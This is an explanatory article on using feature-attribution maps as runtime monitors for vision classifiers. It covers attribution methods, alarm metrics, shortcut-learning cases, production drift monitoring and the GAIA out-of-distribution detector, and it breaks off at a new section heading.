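# Feature attributions as a runtime check on vision models, and the online repair of model defects

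## Attribution maps and runtime monitors

An attribution map scores how much each part of an image contributed to one output of a vision model. The scores may belong to single pixels, to regions or to features inside the model, and people usually view them as a heat map over the image. Researchers devised these maps to explain decisions after the fact. For example, an eye specialist could check which spots on a retinal photograph had contributed to a model's diagnosis. A later proposal is to use the maps while the model is in service. Software computes a map along with each decision, compares it with the maps of ordinary images, and raises an alarm when it differs too much. If the map also helps to locate the fault, engineers may be able to correct the model without retraining it.

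### From pixels to a confidence

To a classifier, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, so 150,528 numbers go in. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers that training has set), adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer puts out one raw score for each class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

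$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a traffic-sign model has three classes and gives "stop" a logit of 4, "speed limit" 2 and "yield" 1. The softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the model outputs "stop". The highest probability, 0.844, is the confidence baseline, the simplest score of how far to trust the prediction. It requires no extra computation. But softmax probabilities always sum to one across the model's classes, even for a photograph of a cow, which belongs to none of them. So 0.844 is not a measured chance of being right, and neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

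While engineers develop a model, they can compare every output with a label, the correct answer that somebody has assigned to the test image. In service the labels mostly stop, because there would be little reason to run the model if a person still labelled every image. In radiology, AI tools commonly run unmonitored after deployment, as Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. Checking them takes laborious annotation by radiologists, so most reviews are retrospective and cover a small part of the cases. Checking becomes harder still if radiologists no longer read the images at all. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses that plan for the United Kingdom and notes that the usual audits of discrepancies would end too, unless radiologists kept reporting a random sample.

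In other fields the labels do arrive, but late. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which is confirmed only once a dispute ends, and loan defaults, which happen months after the decision. Some labels never arrive. A bank, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment and found that label delays held up outcome-based monitoring, while signals that need no label, such as missing inputs and late data, gave earlier warning. Those signals describe a system over weeks or months, but an alarm about one image needs evidence from that image and from how the model processed it.

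### Gradients, and the path from a black image

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution maps formally. A classifier takes an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and returns a list of class probabilities. An attribution method takes the same image and a target class, normally the predicted one, and returns an $H \times W$ grid giving each location's importance to that class's probability. The resulting map depends largely on how the method defines "importance". Below, $F$ is the output being explained (a logit or a probability), $x$ is the input and $x_i$ is one of its values.

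The simplest definition is the input gradient $\partial F / \partial x_i$, the rate at which $F$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. One forward pass computes $F$, and one backward pass, as in training, computes the derivatives for all pixels. Their absolute values form the map.

However, a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of $x$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, so it assigns no credit to $x$ for a change that $x$ alone caused. Softmax outputs also flatten. At a probability of 0.999, the derivative with respect to the class's own logit is about 0.001.

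Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal. For images this is usually all black (it has nothing to do with the confidence baseline). The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that each value has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

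As an example of integrated gradients, take a two-value "image" with $F = x_1 x_2$, input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The path from baseline to input is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $3\alpha$ on the path and averages 1.5, so $x_1$ receives 2 × 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, which equals $2\alpha$ and averages 1, so $x_2$ receives 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions sum to 6, which is the output. Multiplying each input by its gradient at (2, 3) would give 6 and 6, which sum to twice the output.

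The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path. In the example, 20 points yield 3.15 for each value and a total of 6.30, which is five per cent too high; 300 points yield a total of 6.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough in practice, and they advise developers to compare the total with the known difference and add steps if it is off. A correct total does not prove that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used.

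The split also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (2, 0) instead, $x_1$ does not change, so it receives 0 and $x_2$ receives all 6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a nearly identical example to argue that neither answer is wrong, because each compares the input with a different baseline. In an image, a black pixel matches a black baseline and therefore scores zero, even if the model relies heavily on its being black.

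### Regions, coalitions, relevance and attention

Grad-CAM gives up pixel detail for simplicity. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that each respond to some pattern and roughly preserve its position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of $F$ over the $Z$ positions of each map to obtain one weight, adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative results to zero:

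$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position with activations 4 and 1 scores 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. A position with activations 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The final grid often has 7 by 7 cells, so in a 224 by 224 pixel image each score covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

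The design also assumes that positions in the feature maps match positions in the image, which is hardly true of some newer networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks and recorded how often the highest point of each map fell inside a box around the object. For Grad-CAM, it did so 98% of the time on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but only 55% of the time on a transformer with linear attention, which is below the roughly 61% expected from a random point.

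Shapley-based estimates come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are pixels or regions. Start from the baseline and insert the features of the real image one at a time, in random order; a feature's Shapley value is the average change in $F$ at the moment it enters. With $N$ the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the output when only those in the subset $S$ are present,

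$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

For $F = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the Shapley value credits each input with 3, because whichever enters first adds nothing and the second adds 6, and each input's credit is its average over the two orders. Integrated Gradients gives the same result. The methods differ on $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller value, and the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

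Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ input features, which is infeasible for images. Even a single random ordering of the pixels in a 100-by-100 image takes 10,000 calls to the network. KernelSHAP instead samples a limited number of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the values. GradientSHAP, a randomised variant of Integrated Gradients, draws baselines from the training data and averages gradients at random points between the baselines and the input. Sampling subsets can be unreliable because an image with half its regions blanked out may resemble nothing in the training data, and the model's output on it may mean little.

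Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output, whose value counts as the total relevance. Under the basic rule, each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a neuron has relevance 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores again sum to the output. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator because it is sometimes close to zero. The map can depend on a network's wiring as well as on the function it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that produce identical outputs for every input but have different LRP maps.

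Vision transformers seem to have a built-in attribution map. They cut the image into patches, and in every layer a matrix of attention weights determines how much each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, $R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)R_{L-1}$ with $R_0 = I$, where $A_L$ is the attention matrix of layer $L$ and the identity matrix $I$ represents the signal that bypasses the attention step. The map is the row of the resulting matrix that belongs to the token the model uses to predict the class.

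This is only a possible explanation. Sarpong and Commey point to work in which different attention weights left the prediction nearly unchanged, and a patch can affect the output by routes other than attention. Rollout doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same map whichever class one wants to explain. It also needs that special token, which only one of the seven transformers in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark had. On that network, the maps barely changed when the input changed slightly, but they were also nearly flat.

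### What each map costs

A monitor has to produce its map while the system is waiting, so the number of passes through the network matters a good deal.

| Method | Passes per map | Do the scores sum to the output, or to its change from the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | Yes, under the basic rule |
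| Attention rollout | 1 forward | No |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 forward, as many backward | Yes |
| GradientSHAP | 1 forward and 1 backward per sample | On average |
| KernelSHAP | 1 forward per sampled subset | Yes |

Nishankar and colleagues timed attribution methods on one graphics processor. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM took a few tens of milliseconds, and Integrated Gradients took about half a second. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in $F$, took 11 seconds. A camera at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. Variants of the faster methods can also be slow. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), Score-CAM, which replaces Grad-CAM's gradient with one forward pass for every feature map, ran about eight times slower than Grad-CAM. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), an adaptive path method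 averaged 2,040 steps, while competing methods used a fixed 200.

Engineers have to keep using whichever attribution method they pick. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A monitor whose normal range was set using one combination of method, baseline and layer would flag almost anything as abnormal if used with a different combination.

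### From a score to an alarm

A runtime monitor watches a deployed model and raises an alarm on individual inputs or outputs. The simplest kind computes a score $s(x)$, which rises as a decision looks less normal, and raises the alarm when $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies this rule to robots, with a score for impending failure. The score can also be based on confidence, as one minus the highest softmax probability, which is 0.156 for the stop sign above. Or it can be based on attribution maps, by measuring how far a map lies from those of clean images. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021) built such a monitor in *MISA* to detect planted trigger patterns, and introduced the term misattribution for a map outside the clean range.

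*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a classification task with the classes "accept" and "reject". It tests monitors for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. If the monitor accepts a dangerous image, the hazard remains, while rejecting safe images makes the system less available.

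A small set of counts shows how researchers measure both kinds of error. Say that 14 images pass through a model, and that its decisions are abnormal (wrong, for instance, or caused by manipulation) on four of them. The monitor gives those four the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The ten normal decisions score 0.7, 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
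|---|---|---|
| Abnormal (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Normal (10) | 2 | 8 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of abnormal decisions that set off the alarm, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of normal decisions that set it off, 2 of 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of alarms set off by abnormal decisions, 3 of 5, or 60%.

All three figures change with the threshold. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal decision scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The 4 abnormal and 10 normal decisions here form 40 such pairs. The abnormal scores of 0.9 and 0.8 are each higher than all ten normal scores, 0.6 is higher than nine and 0.3 is higher than five, so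 the AUROC is 34/40, or 0.85. It would be 0.5 for a score that carried no information and 1 for a perfect score.

A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be nearly useless as an alarm, because AUROC does not account for how rare abnormal decisions are. If the monitor still flags 75% of abnormal decisions and 20% of normal ones, but only 100 decisions in 10,000 are abnormal, it raises 75 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, and its precision falls from 60% to under 4%. Fang and colleagues found a similar problem with a monitor for a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. The monitor used five extra networks and treated their disagreement with the detector as a warning. When 30% of all patients had a bleed, correcting the errors it flagged among scans the detector had marked clear would have improved accuracy by a relative 3.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. When 5% had one, the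 gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate 1.4%.

Engineers can set the threshold $\tau$ without examples of abnormal decisions. They run the monitor on images they know to be normal and choose the score that only 5% of them exceed, which gives a false positive rate of about 5% on similar images. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* does this more carefully, applying conformal prediction to successful robot runs. This statistical technique guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate as long as new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs, a condition that often fails in the field. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports that blur, noise or fog changes an object detector's recall, precision and false alarm rate at the same confidence threshold.

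## What counts as an abnormal decision

Engineers have to define a normal decision before they can set a threshold using normal images. Researchers call four kinds of decision abnormal: a wrong answer, a right answer reached from the wrong evidence, an answer about an unfamiliar input, and an answer caused by manipulation. One decision can be several of these at once, but confirming each takes different information.

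| Kind | What makes it abnormal | Can the answer be right? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The output differs from the correct label | No | The label |
| Wrong evidence | The output depends on a spurious feature | Yes | Changing that feature and running the model again |
| Unfamiliar input | The image is unlike the training images | Yes, unless the model has no class for it | The training data and an agreed measure of likeness |
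| Manipulation | Somebody altered the image or the training data to steer the output | Only by coincidence | The history of the image or the training data |

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs that a model classifies correctly its scope. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the scope is

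$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect monitor rejects everything outside it. The scope is exact, but it belongs to one model, and another network trained on the same data would have a different one.

Whether an image is unfamiliar depends on the training data, and the boundary is vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, in three steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but the images did not clearly become unfamiliar at any step. A monitor that rejected every image at the mildest step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

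The same researchers then simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also got some ordinary test images wrong. With blurred, brightened or attacked images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. That standard is right if only the answer matters, but it treats every correct answer as acceptable, regardless of what the network based it on.

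### Clever Hans, and how researchers found him in a classifier

A model shows what researchers call a Clever Hans effect when it gives right answers by relying on a spurious feature. The name comes from Hans, a horse from around 1900 who seemed able to count. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he was right about 90% of the time, but he took the answer from the questioner's reactions.

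*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a clear case in a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that is not a neural network. The classifier recognised horses well on a public photo collection, but for some horse pictures its LRP maps centred on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" output considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider, and its output barely changed when the tag was removed.

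Looking through maps one by one takes experts a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues devised Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every image of a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix. A large gap between neighbouring eigenvalues suggests that the maps form distinct groups. A person then looks at examples from each group and judges whether the model's strategy for that group is valid. The horse maps formed four groups: one for horse and rider, one for hurdles and other riding scenery, one for the source tag in portrait pictures, and one for the tag in landscape pictures.

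SpRAy also revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they checked the maps by hand. The software padded the borders of pictures to make them square, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. The neural network had learned to use the padding as evidence for "aeroplane", and its output changed considerably when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

### Hard cases

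The four kinds are easiest to distinguish in medicine. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% were labelled with pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital, where the hospital can't help to rank the images.

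Suppose this network correctly reports pneumonia in a Mount Sinai patient, mostly because of the metal token that technicians there place in the corner of the image. The answer is right, the image is familiar and nobody has tampered with it, but the evidence is wrong. An attribution map might reveal the token, but images can also contain subtler traces of the hospital they came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and on average 35.7 of 49 image regions were each enough alone for it to do so with at least 95% certainty. If a diagnosis relied on evidence spread that widely, its map would show no suspicious spot.

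Chest tubes are harder to classify. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that responds to tubes would often be right in most hospitals. But it could miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. Tubes are the wrong evidence for finding these patients, despite their real connection with the disease, so someone has to specify the model's purpose before anyone can judge its evidence. Testing in a new hospital won't always expose such cases. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that a patient's sex, for example, can be a shortcut in both the old hospital and the new one.

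A rare but valid image poses the opposite problem. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, recorded how much each neuron in a hidden layer contributed to a decision and compared the result with prototypes, the typical patterns for the class. In one flamingo picture, the water contributed more than usual and the colour red less. The network still recognised the flamingo, and the decision was uncommon but not wrong. The same method found a group of pictures of cats sitting in cardboard boxes, in which the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". Those pictures were also valid and uncommon, but the evidence was bad, so distance from the typical pattern doesn't separate the two cases.

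Intent distinguishes manipulation from a fault. Guérin and colleagues ask whether changing random pixels counts as an attack if it produces a few extra errors. A faulty camera could produce the same image. A monitor can detect traces that attacks tend to leave, but someone has to investigate where the image came from to establish whether it was an attack.

### One decision, a lasting defect, and drift

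A defect is a lasting fault in the model that causes many related abnormal decisions. One example is the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on source tags. This explains why it classified a Ferrari as a horse, but also why it classified tagged horses correctly, which counting errors would not have revealed. An error may also occur without a defect. One network in Guérin and colleagues' experiments misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and those images may have nothing in common. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of a defect. To establish one, engineers need several related cases or an experiment, such as pasting the tag onto other pictures.

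Drift is a change in a whole population of inputs or decisions. It can happen while the model stays the same, and large companies have used attributions to detect it. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe an alert at Google in October 2019. A model that recommended content to billions of users had begun to rely much less on one input feature, because an infrastructure migration had left that feature missing in many cases. After an engineer retrained the model, it relied more on two other features and regained its lost accuracy. Google's method averages the absolute attribution of each feature over many predictions in production and compares it with the average in training. The comparison runs every 24 hours by default, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*.

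Amazon's system compares rankings. It sorts the features by their attribution in production, then adds up their training attributions $a$ in that order, giving less weight to lower places:

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{a(f'_i)}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $f'_i$ is the feature in place $i$ in production. Dividing this sum by the same sum in the training order gives the NDCG, which is 1 if the order has not changed. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives an example from college admissions. In training the attributions are 0.70 for the SAT score, 0.50 for the grade average and 0.05 for class rank, and in production the order is reversed. The sum is 0.715 in the production order and 1.040 in the training order, so the NDCG is 0.69. The system raises an alert because this is below the threshold of 0.90. The threshold allows some reordering. If only the SAT score and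 the grade average changed places, the NDCG would be 0.93 and the system would not raise an alert. It also would not raise one if every attribution changed but the order stayed the same.

Meta uses attributions mainly to find the cause of a problem that it already knows about. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for advertising models, for which clicks soon show whether predictions are too high or too low. When predictions are off, software takes up to 10,000 examples each from before and during the problem, replaces each feature with a default value and records how much the prediction changes. A feature's importance is the median size of the non-zero changes, multiplied by the share of examples in which the prediction changed. Experts then examine the 30 features whose importance shifted most. In 11 test cases,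 these lists included 68% of the corrupted features, against 35% for a correlation-based method that needs less computation. The team also tried the same scores as a continuous alarm, but precision was low because other kinds of drift also changed the scores.

None of these systems can be used to assess a single prediction, because they monitor only aggregates. If a feature's absolute attribution averages 0.4 over 10,000 predictions, changing one prediction's value from 0.4 to 4.0 raises the average only to 0.40036. A busy holiday season can also shift every average while each individual decision remains sound. Taly and Sato list drift that does not harm accuracy as one cause of false alarms.

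A further obstacle with images is that a given pixel may show sky in one picture and a horse in the next, whereas "SAT score" means the same thing for every applicant. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the attribution maps for ships, the average mostly highlighted the centre of the picture. Google offers its attribution monitoring for tabular models. According to AWS, Amazon's Model Monitor can compute statistics on an image classifier's output but not its input. Obz AI, a monitoring platform built for vision models, stores attribution maps for people to look at. According to Chung and Binda (2025), in *Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI*, it flags outliers using statistics and embeddings of the images themselves.

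Both cloud companies are also withdrawing from this business. On 30 July 2026 Amazon closed Model Monitor to new customers, along with Clarify, the tool that computes its attributions. Existing customers can keep using both, but Amazon plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends running the open-source SHAP library on a schedule instead. Google Cloud deprecated its attribution service in March 2026 and will shut it down in March 2027.

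### Three premises behind the alarm

Judging one decision by its attribution map requires a different argument from the one for drift. It has three premises:

1. Normal decisions give maps within a limited range.
2. Abnormal decisions give maps outside that range.
3. Maps reflect what the model used.

A map outside the range justifies an alarm if maps of normal decisions stay within it, and the absence of an alarm justifies some trust if maps of abnormal decisions fall outside it. An alarm could work even with unfaithful maps if they differed reliably between normal and abnormal decisions. But the maps must be faithful if engineers want to conclude that the evidence was wrong, or to locate the defect.

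The check assumes that attribution maps for normal decisions stay within a limited range. Researchers could refute this by collecting correct, well-founded decisions about familiar images, setting the range on half of them and showing that many of the rest fall outside it. It would be just as damaging if the range had to be so wide that it also included abnormal maps. This is a concern because a network may use different evidence for the same class, recognising one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails. Dreyer and colleagues therefore model each class as several clusters. In a test with closely related animal classes, they measured how well a poor fit to one class exposed images of the others. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.83, depending on the network, so the ranges exist but overlap considerably.

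Several confirmed abnormal decisions had ordinary attribution maps, so abnormal decisions don't always produce unusual maps. In Dreyer and colleagues' study, the most characteristic feature of the typical "carton" decision was a Chinese watermark laid over the picture. A check that compares maps with the typical one would pass a carton recognised by its watermark and might flag one recognised by its shape. The network also labelled a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset "Windsor tie", and the decision looked typical because many training pictures of ties were blurred.

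Attribution maps cannot show that a model is ignoring something important, whatever range is chosen as normal. In an example from Taly and Sato, the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model copies the first input. The model is always right in training, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong in production, where the second input is always 1. In production, the second input still has zero attribution, and the first input's attributions are the same as in training.

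Cleaning the reference images helps only partly. Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting a monitor based on the network's internal features, and the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%. But a tagged horse has the correct label, so this step would not remove it. A monitor also can't learn by itself to disregard the tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification (2020)* describes an anomaly detector that was meant to flag horses but gave high anomaly scores to the watermark in the corner instead, because it had no information that the watermark was spurious. People therefore have to inspect the typical decisions before software uses them as the standard. Planted triggers are easier to monitor for because clean images do not contain them.

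If changing a highlighted feature does not affect a model's output, or changing an unhighlighted one does, that is evidence that the attribution map does not reflect what the model used. DeGrave and colleagues tested this on their COVID-19 models, whose maps often highlighted the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. They swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, and the predictions shifted towards the class that each marker usually accompanied. The shift was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is good evidence that the maps were right about the markers, but it does not establish that they showed everything else the models used. DeGrave and colleagues turned to image-generating networks partly because those could reveal a broader range of features.

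## Turning an attribution map into an anomaly score

The attribution map of a 224 by 224 pixel image can hold 50,176 scores, which a monitor has to reduce to one number. Adding up the map's pixel-by-pixel differences from the average map of normal images would mostly measure where the object is.

Researchers have tried four other designs, which differ in the data they need, and have tested each on only some kinds of abnormal decision.

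| Design | Data it needs | What it assumes | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient statistics | Only normal images, to set the threshold | Unfamiliar images disturb the gradients in hidden layers | Unfamiliar inputs |
| Learned range of maps | Labelled images, including some that the model gets wrong | Correct decisions about a class give similar maps | Wrong answers |
| Prototypes of feature contributions | Many training images of every class | Each class has a few typical patterns of contributions | Unfamiliar inputs and images of related classes |
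| Comparison of concepts | A list of concepts, a vision-language model, and examples of good and bad decisions | Good and bad decisions about a class involve different concepts | Wrong answers and images altered by an attack |

### Gradient statistics

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the gradients behind Grad-CAM maps for familiar and unfamiliar images. On unfamiliar images, fewer gradients were exactly zero, and the averages that Grad-CAM uses as weights were noisier, with more extreme values. *GAIA* derived an anomaly score from each difference.

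GAIA-Z counts the gradients that are not zero. Let $A^{kl}$ be the feature map of channel $k$ in layer $l$, with $W \times H$ positions, and let $S_c$ be the logit of the predicted class. The channel's score is the share of positions with a non-zero gradient:

$$\epsilon_Z^{kl} = \frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|$$

A tiny feature map with the gradients 0, 0.3, 0 and 0 scores 0.25, and one with 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0 scores 0.5. The anomaly score of the image is the Frobenius norm of all the channel scores, which means squaring them, adding them up and taking the root:

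$$\Delta(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{l,k}\big(\epsilon^{kl}\big)^2}$$

The combined score for the two maps is 0.56. If an unfamiliar image raised their individual scores to 0.75 and 1, the combined score would be 1.25. Squaring keeps the many small values in early layers from outweighing a few extreme ones, and it worked better than plain addition.

GAIA-A uses the averages. For each channel, it takes the mean gradient $\bar g^{kl}$ of the network's last feature map with respect to $A^{kl}$. It divides this by the root of $\bar g_{\text{last}}$, the mean gradient of $\sum_c \log p_c$ with respect to that last feature map:

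$$\epsilon_A^{kl} = \frac{|\bar g^{kl}|}{\sqrt{|\bar g_{\text{last}}|}}$$

With averages of 0.06 and 0.04, the channel scores 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. The same Frobenius norm then combines the channels.

The denominator makes the score depend on the model's confidence. For a model with $C$ classes, the derivative of $\sum_c \log p_c$ with respect to the logit $z_c$ is $1 - Cp_c$. It is zero for every class if all classes are equally likely, and it becomes large in magnitude if one class dominates. An uncertain prediction therefore tends to have a small denominator and a high anomaly score. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the numerator alone reached an AUROC of 0.846, the denominator alone 0.845 and the ratio 0.919. So GAIA-A combines attribution with confidence, and the gradients inside the network clearly improve detection.

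Chen and colleagues explain the shift in gradients by writing the model's output as a Taylor series in the activations. Every term that involves an activation contains a derivative with respect to it, so if that derivative is always zero, the activation gets no attribution. They argue that the network can ignore most features of a familiar image but is uncertain which features matter in an unfamiliar one, which produces many small non-zero attributions. The algebra supports only the step from zero gradients to zero attribution. The claim that unfamiliar images produce fewer zeros rests on observations of particular networks and might not hold for others.

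The main experiments tested how well the monitors separated a network's ordinary test images from images in other datasets, such as house numbers, textures and landscapes. The table gives each monitor's FPR95 (lower is better), which is the share of unfamiliar images it accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

| Familiar images and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Confidence baseline | Best other method |
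|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 3.3% | 12.7% | 50.6% | 26.4% (ASH) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 29.1% | 69.0% | 82.8% | 74.5% (ReAct) |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 52.9% | 37.4% | 77.0% | 32.2% (ASH) |

ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing its score, and ReAct caps unusually high ones. ASH did better than both versions of GAIA on ImageNet, but ASH needed careful tuning, whereas GAIA's only setting to tune is the choice of layers. On ImageNet, GAIA-A had an AUROC of 0.61 when it used the first of the network's four blocks and 0.92 when it used the last.

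The averages also hide some failures. With CIFAR-100 and a different network, WideResNet-40, GAIA-Z let through 15% of the house numbers but 87% of the TinyImageNet images, which show everyday objects. The confidence baseline let through 77% of the TinyImageNet images. Chen and colleagues also concede that GAIA works less well on vision transformers.

A later comparison found a more serious limit. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, used both versions of GAIA as competitors for their own detector. For each dataset they chose two networks with similar designs and similar accuracy. One had learned only from that dataset. The other had first learned from a much larger collection of images, and engineers had then fine-tuned it. These are the average AUROCs:

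| Familiar images and training | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.640 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.727 | 0.879 | 0.715 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 0.687 | 0.474 | 0.617 |

The new tests broadly confirm the original result for networks trained from scratch, but mostly not for pretrained ones, where GAIA-A did slightly worse than chance on ImageNet. With the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, GAIA-Z also fell well below 0.5 on some datasets, meaning it tended to rate unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones.

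Seleznova and colleagues think this happens because GAIA looks for symptoms of abnormal behaviour, which broad pretraining probably suppresses. Some other detectors model the regular pattern of familiar images and measure the distance from it. The explanation fits their results, but the two networks in each pair also differed in size. Many engineers start from a pretrained network, and they can't assume that GAIA will work on it without first trying it on some unfamiliar images. This reduces GAIA's main advantage, which is that it needs no data.

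### Learning the range of normal maps

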